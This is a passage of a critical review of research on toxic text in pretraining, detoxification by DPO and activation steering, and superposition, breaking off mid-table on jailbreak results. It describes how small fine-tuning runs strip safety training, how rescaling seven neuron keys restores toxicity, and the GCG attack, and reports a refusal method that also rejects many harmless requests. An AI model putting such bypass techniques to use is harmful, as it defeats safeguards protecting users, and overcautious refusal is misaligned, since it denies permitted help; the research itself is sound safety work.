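to it, summing over all the neurons. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero. The key therefore determines when a neuron fires, and the value determines what happens when it does. Adding a value vector to x makes the model more likely to write the words whose own vectors point in a similar direction.

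To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless comments using the model's final-layer activity. The probe was right 94% of the time. It is a direction in the model's 1,024-dimensional space, so they could search the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors for those closest to it in direction. These mostly promoted swearwords and insults. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

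The researchers then tested whether these vectors cause toxic output. They used 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that are especially likely to provoke it. GPT-2's average Perspective score on these prompts was 0.453. Subtracting one toxic value vector while the model generated text lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

The DPO training used pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with the ordinary continuation preferred and the toxic one rejected. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, and the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by only about 0.07. Yet the parameters had hardly changed, and nearly all of them, including the toxic keys and values, pointed in almost the same directions as before, with cosine similarities above 0.99 (1 means the same direction).

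The toxic neurons were firing less because x had changed by the time it reached them. DPO had slightly altered the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were nearly inactive on these prompts, with σ just below zero. Their value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the change in x, but multiplying them by a small negative number reverses that direction. Each one therefore moves x slightly away from the toxic keys, and together they move it far enough to reduce the toxic neurons' firing.

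As an invented example, suppose k · x is 2 for a neuron that promotes a swearword, so the neuron fires at about 1.95. After DPO, k · x is 0.1 and the neuron fires at about 0.05, so it barely promotes the swearword, although the neuron itself hasn't changed. Multiplying the key by 10 would raise k · x to 1 and make the neuron fire at about 0.84 again.

Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the detoxified model by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency. They explain this by saying that longer keys enlarge the region of x in which the neurons fire. But by their formula, multiplying k by 10 changes the size of k · x without changing whether it is positive. If so, the detoxified model must have left these neurons slightly active on many prompts, though the formula omits some constant terms that could complicate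 this.

A more serious weakness is that the team generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 along the probe's direction, so DPO trained the model to avoid the same direction they later studied. Training on abuse written by people might have changed the model in other ways.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that the original account was incomplete. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and left the other neurons unchanged. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 3% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that DPO doesn't work mainly by quieting these neurons.

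Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction. DPO also strengthened neurons that push away from toxic words, which the earlier study did not cover. The value vectors were again nearly unchanged, so the toxicity was still in the model. But restoring toxic output in a larger model might take more than adjusting seven neurons.

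### Losing safety through fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune models for their own purposes, though few would edit individual neurons. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* tested how fine-tuning affects Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers fine-tuned both models, gave them 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's rules, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were.

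Training on 10 to 100 examples of harmful answers undid most of the safety training in both models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20. Ten other examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic, and only taught the models to put obedience first, also worked. Training on harmless data did less damage. The researchers suggest that a model may lose its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

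Ten examples can't teach a model to answer hundreds of unrelated harmful requests, so most of that ability must have survived safety training. This fits what Lee and colleagues found with DPO, although following a harmful instruction is different from writing insults. Maini and colleagues later measured how much safety their own pretrained models lost after benign fine-tuning.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites several studies that trace safety behaviour to a small part of the model. One found that about 50 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) control it in Llama models, and another found that a single neuron is enough to bypass the safeguards. If refusals depend on so little of the model, it is less surprising that a little fine-tuning can disrupt them.

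In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used three different methods to train three base models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The most effective method was ORPO, which, like DPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It reduced the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 65.5% to 1.2% on one set of harmful requests, but the model then refused 34.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 6.0% before training. None of the methods produced refusals that were both robust and easy to correct afterwards while preserving the model's general ability.

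They also suggest that models learn what counts as harmful in pretraining. In almost every model, replacing activity from one kind of prompt with activity from another affected refusals, even when they did this at the first layer. This is weak evidence, because first-layer activity is still close to the words of the prompt, so replacing it may be much like replacing the prompt itself.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

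Because post-training leaves toxicity in the model, Li and colleagues want the model to learn it well, while Maini and colleagues want to keep raw toxic text out of the training data. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) agree with Maini and colleagues about models with openly available parameters. They argue that safety for these models has to start with the data, because developers can't check what a model writes once other people are running it, and users can quickly undo its safety training. As an example, they say that the safety tools Meta released with Llama 3.1 failed. The study they cite is from 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed, but the fine-tuning results for Llama 2 support the same point. They propose rewriting the worst of the harmful text rather than deleting everything harmful.

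There is also some evidence for Li and colleagues' view. Yang and colleagues found that they could detoxify Llama-3.1-8B without retraining by adjusting neurons' activity according to how their value vectors lined up with the toxicity direction. At a setting that reduced toxicity exactly as much as DPO did, the loss on Wikipedia text rose only from 1.94 to 1.96, compared with 2.69 after DPO. The adjusted model did worse than the DPO model on another measure, the number of words its continuations shared with the real Wikipedia text. The method needs a direction that reliably represents toxicity, and Li and colleagues expect more toxic text to provide one.

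But we can't tell which side is right from the premise alone, because it concerns what post-training does to a model that has already learned toxic text. To settle the question, researchers need to compare models pretrained on different amounts of that text, but the fine-tuning study and the studies by Lee, Yang and their colleagues all used models that someone else had pretrained.

The answer may also depend on who can access the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it or edit its neurons, so its developer has good reason to care about what remains in the model after safety training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning can prevent both, and may care more about how cleanly it can suppress toxicity.

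### What developers filter now

Later developers have mostly filtered something, often sexual content. According to Arnett and colleagues, Meta itself excluded pages from blocklisted web addresses when it built the corpus for Llama 3. Such lists can remove a lot of pornography, but they don't target the insults and slurs on ordinary websites. Dolma, the corpus behind the open OLMo models, went further and used classifiers to filter both hateful and sexual text. Some developers disclose very little. When *Dolma* reviewed other companies' practices in 2024, its researchers knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data for Anthropic's Claude.

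Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the corpus, along with sensitive personal information. Reflection says it did this to reduce safety risks, and it plans to add filters for individual types of harm. The report doesn't specify whether insults or hate speech counted as unsafe.

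Reflection's account of its safety filtering also does not compare Beam with a model trained without the filters, even though Reflection tests changes to its pretraining data on a series of smaller models before adopting them. Those tests measure how efficiently the models learn and how well they perform, but not how toxic they are or how easily they can be made safe. Reflection did include well-written pages on taboo subjects, which a crude filter might throw away, when it tested its classifier for text quality.

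Reflection still needs safety training despite filtering. It used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train Beam to refuse harmful requests. The reinforcement learning made Beam refuse more of them but also answer fewer harmless ones, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. In Reflection's own tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

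## How 4chan text changes a model's internal representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues expect that more toxic text in pretraining gives a model an internal direction for toxicity that overlaps less with the directions for unrelated concepts, so developers can suppress toxicity without disturbing those concepts. They tested this on a tiny artificial network and then trained language models on varying amounts of text from 4chan. The language models trained on 4chan text recognised toxicity slightly better. But Li and colleagues measured the overlap only in the tiny network, so it remains a guess that 4chan text reduced it in the language models.

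### Superposition

A layer of a neural network stores its current state as a list of M numbers, or a point in M-dimensional space. At most M directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so a network that gave every concept its own perpendicular direction could represent only M concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more concepts by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, any concept whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

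This drawback is minor when concepts are rare, because two rare concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

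They then changed how often one of five otherwise identical concepts occurred. The other four directions moved away from that concept's direction when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once the concept was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to stop representing it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a toy model where many concepts differ in frequency. The most common ones end up nearly perpendicular to the rest, and the rarer ones overlap more.

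Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like the rare concept in the toy model, whose direction lies close to those of more common concepts. In the toy model, a rare concept can also end up with no direction at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the term "partial representation" for cases where a network overlaps some concepts and drops others. Toxicity probably isn't dropped in practice, since Welbl and colleagues could still train a fairly accurate toxicity classifier on the activations of a model that had seen only the cleanest fifth of C4. But nobody knows how much of this geometry carries over to language models, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

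### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere just as much, since suppressing one concept strengthens the other. It considers only the closest neighbour, so a concept that overlaps slightly with many others would score low, even though suppressing it might disturb all of them.

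Some entanglement is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions, and the minimum follows from a known result about N directions in M dimensions. If we square the cosines of all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, the total is always at least N²/M. The N self-pairs contribute 1 each. That leaves at least N²/M − N to be shared among the N(N − 1) other pairs, an average of (N − M)/((N − 1)M). At least one pair must be at or above the average, so the largest entanglement is at least

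√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

This is known as the Welch bound. For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions it is √(8/44), or 0.43.

In Li and colleagues' toy network, 0.43 is a lower bound on the entanglement of the most entangled concept, though they apply it to the average. The network can't reach this bound, because every pair of its 12 directions would have to overlap equally, and in four dimensions at most six directions can do that. The best arrangement of 12 has a largest overlap of 0.5.

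### The toy experiment

The toy network is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, but with only four layers and a four-dimensional internal state. Li and colleagues trained it on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains. Each chain is a rule for choosing the next symbol from the current one, and all three use the same four symbols. A chain that cycles through A, B, C and D can produce four sequences, depending on where it starts. Three chains therefore give 12 sequences, and Li and colleagues treat each one as a concept.

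They made one chain rarer than the other two and varied how much data it contributed. On each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds. To find the direction for each sequence, they trained linear probes to tell the sequences apart using the network's internal state.

The sequences from the two common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Entanglement for the rare chain's sequences started higher, then dropped sharply to nearly the same level as their data increased. This supports the idea that a rare concept gets a more entangled direction. But 0.8 is a lot of overlap, equivalent to an angle of only 37 degrees, and far from the best possible arrangement. These networks used their space inefficiently, so they may not be a good guide to models that use it well.

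The experiment also stops once the rare chain is as common as the others, so it shows that rarity harms a concept's representation, but not that making a concept more common than its neighbours improves it. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggest that it does, but that the other concepts are then represented less well, because the space has a fixed size. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of three directions in a plane, where moving one away from the other two pushes those two together. In a language model, the loss might be spread over thousands of concepts and be very hard to detect.

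### The Olmo-1B models

For the real experiment, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of Olmo-1B, a small open language model. The training data was about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the mix, in steps of 5%. They trained two models with different seeds for each mix. They describe the model as having 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and an internal state of 1,024 numbers. GPT-2 medium has the same dimensions but only about 350 million parameters, so either this description or the "1B" seems to be wrong.

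Every mix contained the same amount of C4. This avoids the main problem with the filtering experiments of Longpre and colleagues, in which the strictest filters also removed a lot of useful text. But the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% 4chan text to 25.7 billion at 25%, an increase of 28%. Training a model on the same amount of extra text from a polite forum would have shown how much of any improvement came from the toxicity.

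The 4chan text is much more mixed than Li and colleagues suggest when they call it "(almost) completely toxic". It comes from 134.5 million posts on the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, which Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected for *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). They scored the posts with Perspective, and only 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The true share is probably higher, because Perspective may miss the board's slang and coded antisemitism. Still, a lot of the text is ordinary political argument, written in short, informal posts that look very different from the web pages in C4. A model trained on it learns about forum conversation as well as abuse.

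The second column of the table below gives an estimate of how toxic each mix was by Perspective's standard. The estimate combines the 37% with the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues measured for C4, and assumes that toxic documents and posts are about as long as others. The last two columns measure general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues compared the MMLU scores after equal amounts of training, which removes the advantage of the longer runs.

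| 4chan text in the mix | Estimated toxic text | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 31.2% | 52% |
| 5% | 2% | 31.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 4% | 32.1% | 51% |
| 15% | 6% | 32.4% | 51% |
| 20% | 8% | 32.8% | 52% |
| 25% | 10% | 31.4% | 51% |

By this estimate, the mix with 10% 4chan text was about as toxic as GPT-2's training data or the large corpus that Prabhumoye and colleagues measured. Adding up to 10% is therefore closer to restoring the amount of toxic text in an unfiltered corpus, although Li and colleagues describe their experiment as adding toxic text to a clean one.

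The 4chan text seems to have had little effect on general ability. The MMLU score rose steadily to 32.8% and then lost most of the gain, while the average of the other tests stayed flat. Li and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text may have helped. A steady rise over five mixes is unlikely to be chance, but all of these small models score close to random guessing, and two seeds per mix reveal little about how much scores vary between runs.

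### Probes for toxicity

Li and colleagues first prompted each model with four worked examples and asked it whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic, using human ratings as the correct answers. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew, as Longpre and colleagues had expected for models that receive only a few examples.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to compare the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 25% 4chan text. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through each model and recorded the activity of every attention head at the last token. For each of the 384 heads, they trained a linear classifier on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest.

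On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on 4chan text. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, presumably in percentage points, and a p-value of 0.0002. At the middle of that interval, 0.92 points, the average probe classified about 17 more of the 1,792 test statements correctly. This gain is small given that the model's training data contained perhaps 16 times as much toxic text per token.

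The statistics are also hard to interpret. If the test had treated each head as one observation, the p-value should have been far smaller for an interval that narrow. The interval and p-value would fit a comparison of about six pairs of measurements, but Li and colleagues don't explain what they compared. The choice matters because hundreds of heads from one model can't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

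They put more weight on the most accurate attention heads than on the average across heads. The 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy, and their steering method changes the activity of only the 30 most accurate. A small average gain could therefore hide a more useful gain in those heads. They show the larger number of highly accurate heads in a plot but do not test it separately.

### The words closest to the toxicity direction

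Li and colleagues also looked at which words were most closely associated with the toxicity direction. They trained probes on the internal state at each layer, using labelled online comments, and chose the layer with the most accurate probe. Among the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to that probe's direction, they counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model.

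Most of the tokens in both lists have no clear connection to toxicity. The C4 list includes "fool", "hate" and two ethnic slurs, but also "WorldCat", "lava" and many word fragments. The 4chan list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "nearby", "helm" and "Bool". Li and colleagues do not say which tokens they counted as toxic. Reaching 11 in the 4chan list requires counting words that are merely negative, such as "worse" or "dying", or the names of groups.

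The group names are a bigger problem for the theory. The C4 list contains "Gay", and the 4chan list contains both "Jew" and "Jews". Papasavva and colleagues found "Jews" in about 963,000 posts, which made it one of the ten most often mentioned names on the board. A model that learns about abuse from such posts could easily learn to associate any mention of Jewish people with toxicity. That entanglement would be harmful, and more 4chan text could make it worse.

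The toy experiment can't show how a model represents concepts that tend to occur together, because its three chains are independent of one another. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on such concepts. Networks with enough room represented them as perpendicular directions, while those with less room placed the directions side by side or merged them into one. So whether 4chan text separates toxicity from Jewish identity may depend on how much room the model has, as well as on how much of the text it is trained on.

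The choice of layer may also explain some of the difference between the lists. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) lists the words closest to the toxic direction in several layers of GPT-2. Two directions from the middle of the model point mostly towards swearwords, while one from the last layer points towards "and", "the" and single letters. Li and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model, so they may have compared directions from different layers.

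### Accuracy is not entanglement

In their abstract, Li and colleagues write that toxicity gets "a less entangled linear representation" as the share of toxic data rises. In the Olmo models, however, they measured only how accurately a probe detects toxicity. Entanglement depends on the angles between the toxicity direction and the directions for other concepts, and they did not look for those other directions.

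A probe can be perfectly accurate even when two concepts are badly entangled. Suppose toxicity adds (1, 0) to a model's internal state, and an unrelated concept, say cookery, adds (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these directions is 0.8, the same as the average in the toy network. Now score each state (x, y) as 0.6x − 0.8y:

| Text | Internal state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cookery only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
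| Toxicity only | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Both | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |

Although the overlap reduces the gap between toxic and harmless texts from 1 to 0.6, a threshold of 0.3 still identifies every toxic text. In a real model, where the states are noisy, a smaller gap would cause more mistakes, so higher probe accuracy is some evidence of less entanglement. But accuracy would also rise if the model represented toxicity more strongly with the same overlap, or if the probe used another cue, such as mentions of minorities.

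The theory is also hard to test because a language model has more than one direction for toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compared probes from different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the direction rotates substantially from layer to layer. A proper test would have to find the directions for toxicity and many other concepts in every layer, for each mix of training data.

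Li and colleagues also ran the probes only on the two extreme mixes. In their later tests, the models were easiest to detoxify by steering at 10% 4chan text and became harder to detoxify above that, even though detection kept improving up to 25%. This suggests that better recognition isn't the whole explanation. Probes on the 10% model might have shown whether its representation of toxicity was unusually distinct, or whether something else made it easier to steer.

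### Frequency and linear representations in other models

There is better evidence that frequency affects how a model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they fitted a formula of the form

o ≈ Ws + b

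where s is the model's internal state at the subject ("France") and o is the final state from which it predicts the object ("Paris"). They then tested whether the formula captured what the model was really doing, by using it to edit the state for one subject so that the model gave another subject's answer. With the right edit to the state for Miles Davis, for example, the model should predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

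How often these edits succeeded correlated strongly with how often the subject and object had appeared together in the training data (r = 0.82). In the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo, the edits worked over 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The one-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000. It made no difference whether the model reached its threshold early or late in training.

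Li and colleagues present their work as an extension of this finding, and their experiment has the advantage of changing the data directly instead of only observing a correlation. But the finding doesn't transfer easily to toxicity, which is not a relation between pairs of names, and Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work. The numbers are also hard to transfer. If 0.6% of C4 is toxic, even the models with no 4chan text were trained on about 120 million tokens of toxic text. If toxicity had a threshold of a few thousand examples, those models would have passed it very early in training.

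Merullo and colleagues also found that a model can recall a fact correctly without representing it linearly. The larger Olmo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. If the same can happen with toxicity, a model could identify abuse well and still be hard to steer away from producing it.

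Model size may also matter. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to draw conclusions about its effect, but *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) offers an account of factual recall that would explain the lower threshold in the larger Olmo. It proposes that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds the interference from everything else the model has stored. More examples strengthen the signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The paper stresses that superposition inspired this account but does not prove it. If the account also applies to toxicity, a larger model would need less toxic text to form a distinct direction, and adding 4chan posts would help it less. Li and colleagues tested only small models of a single size.

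In a more recent experiment, other changes to the pretraining data also affected how well models separated harmful text from safe text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models first on safe text only, then on a mix that included rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text slightly better when the switch came earlier. The effect was much larger when the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag, so explicit labels may improve a model's representation of harm more than extra examples do. But the models with the most accurate probes, which switched at the very start, were usually not the safest with ordinary text generation. The safest had usually trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining.

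## Whether models trained on 4chan text are easier to detoxify

Li and colleagues tested their main claim by detoxifying the Olmo models. The models trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained only on C4 (the "clean" model), but were usually less toxic after detoxification. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the method and the test set, and it disappears in one of the fairest comparisons. The best evidence for the claim comes from DPO, although the paper focuses on another method, inference-time intervention.

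### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Three of the four researchers had introduced it, with other colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), as a way of making models more truthful. Using it against toxicity takes four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on every attention head, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of the C4 and 4chan models. By their description, each of the 384 heads has an output of 64 numbers.
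2. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues used 30.
3. For each selected head, find a direction θ of length 1 that points from harmless to toxic, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction.
4. At every token the model writes, subtract ασθ from the head's output, where α is the strength of the intervention. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

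Medium steering moves the head's output by eight standard deviations, which is 4 units if σ is 0.5. That is probably far outside the head's normal range, but the model can still write because the method doesn't steer the other 354 heads.

The direction θ can be the probe's own direction or the direction from the average harmless output to the average toxic one. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the direction between the averages worked much better, raising a model's score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3, compared with 34.8 for the probe's direction and 31.2 for a random one. Li and colleagues do not specify which they used for toxicity. They also report no test with a random direction, which could have shown whether 4chan text makes a model easier to steer away from toxicity or just easier to disturb.

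The shift is the same at every token, so a developer can build it into the model by changing some constants, which adds almost no computation when the model runs. Anyone with access to the parameters can change the constants back.

### Steering and prompting

Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to score the completions from 0 to 100. They don't state how many completions they scored per prompt, or whether they averaged the scores or took the highest, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues. To check for damage, they measured loss on OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training data.

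The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. "Instruction" means a prompt asking the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
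| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model, especially on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Weak steering makes it the less toxic of the two. Its ToxiGen score falls by two thirds, from 49.50 to 16.25, while the clean model's falls by only an eighth, from 41.40 to 36.30. Loss rises by 0.03 in both models.

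The instruction also worked better on the 4chan model. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, it cut that model's score by almost half and barely changed the clean model's. This is useful evidence because prompting doesn't depend on finding a direction for toxicity. But the result may have a simpler explanation than a better internal representation. A model trained on web pages and one abusive forum can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, and a forum post is an unlikely continuation of an official-sounding instruction. That would explain a drop to the clean model's level, but the 4chan model's score fell below it. For that to happen, the model would also have to treat some of the abuse in ordinary web pages as if it came from the forum.

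### Comparing the models at equal loss

The same steering strength can push the two models by different amounts, because the method multiplies the strength by σ, which is larger in a model whose activity varies more along the toxicity direction. The 4chan model may have been pushed harder, since medium steering raised its loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by only 0.12. With strong steering, the increases were 0.61 and 0.28.

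The theory behind the experiment is that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts in the 4chan model, so suppressing it should do less damage. At these two strengths, however, it did about twice as much. A stronger push on the 4chan model could explain this, so it is fairer to compare the models when their losses are about the same.

The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses, at 2.85 and 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is much less toxic, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the clean model is slightly less toxic, scoring 13.33 against 14.28. Interpolating linearly between the clean model's medium and strong results gives it a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are practically tied on this benchmark at equal loss.

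The 4chan model compares better with the clean model when steering is gentler. At a loss of 2.65, the same kind of estimate puts the clean model at about 24 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 20.09 for the 4chan model. On ToxiGen, the scores are about 34 for the clean model and 16 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's advantage under steering is large on ToxiGen but modest on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where it disappears as steering gets stronger.

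Strong steering gives the 4chan model the lowest ToxiGen score in the study, 2.63, but raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3. The increase is more than twice the gap in loss between Welbl and colleagues' models with 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters. Very little of it can come from the model getting worse at predicting toxic text, because Gehman and colleagues found that only 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic.

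Li and colleagues claim a new low in toxicity "without harming downstream performance", but they ran the downstream tests only on the base models, before any steering. The only measure of general ability they report after steering is the loss.

A damaged model can also get a low toxicity score by writing nonsense. In an extreme case, *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports that editing a model's internal activity raised its perplexity by more than 9,000 and brought its measured toxicity to zero. The Olmo models were nowhere near as damaged. But loss on ordinary web text doesn't show whether their completions of hateful prompts made sense, and Li and colleagues report no human ratings of those completions.

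### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and DPO to see whether 4chan text helps methods that don't rely on a linear direction. They fine-tuned the models on general collections of instructions and answers, including some about code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse answers.

| 4chan text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss after DPO |
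|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the clean model and the 10% model differ by less than two points on ToxiGen and just over two on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning removed more toxicity from the 10% model, about 12 points on ToxiGen compared with 2 for the clean model, but most of that made up for its higher initial toxicity. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

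The DPO results are much stronger. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the 10% 4chan model scored 13.02 and the clean model 29.67, with almost the same loss. Medium steering did worse, leaving the same 4chan model at 14.28 with a loss 0.12 higher. DPO also doesn't use the ToxiGen probes, so this result avoids some of the problems with the steering tests.

The clean model may have been a weak baseline, though. DPO improved it by less than three points on either test, probably because the training data, UltraFeedback, isn't specifically about toxicity. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on pairs that contrasted toxic text with ordinary text, its toxicity score fell by more than half. A developer who wanted to detoxify a clean model would use pairs like those, and Li and colleagues did not test whether pretraining on 4chan text would still help in that case.

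Their comparison with other methods is also a little too favourable. They write that weak steering of the 4chan model beats all the baselines and has the lowest loss. It does beat supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the clean model, as well as MEDA and INST, two methods of labelling toxic text during pretraining. But strong steering of the clean model gives a lower toxicity score on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and giving the clean model an instruction results in a lower loss. None of the baselines is an output screen like the one that worked so well for Welbl and colleagues.

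### The optimum at 10%

At all three steering strengths, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as Li and colleagues increased the share of 4chan text to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 15% on ToxiGen and at 10% on *RealToxicityPrompts*, but the 10% and 15% models never differed by more than 0.6 points. The optimum is therefore better described as around 10% to 15%.

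This agrees with Li and colleagues' prediction that toxic text helps only up to a threshold. But their theory doesn't explain the rise, because it implies that a concept should keep getting easier to isolate as it becomes more common. One possible explanation is that the base model also becomes more toxic as the share grows, so each treatment has more to undo. Past some point, the added toxicity could outweigh the benefit of a clearer representation.

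The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all started from the same base models, with only two per mix. If both models at one mix were unusually easy to detoxify, every method would do better there. Li and colleagues also chose the 10% model for the main comparison because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, then reported its ToxiGen scores as the main result. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect. But this selection can't explain most of the 20-point gap, or the steady fall in the DPO scores as the share of 4chan text rises from 0% to 10%.

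It is unclear whether the optimum depends on the share of toxic text or the amount. If about 4% of the 10% mix was toxic, as estimated earlier, it contained roughly a billion toxic tokens. A corpus of two trillion tokens, the size of Llama 2's, would contain about 12 billion even if it were only as toxic as C4. A large filtered corpus may therefore already contain enough toxic text if the amount matters, but if the share matters, developers who filter heavily may be making their models harder to detoxify. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

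### Adversarial attacks

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients to keep changing those tokens until the model is likely to comply. They ran it on 200 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions.

| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
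| 10% 4chan text | 82% | 38.5% |

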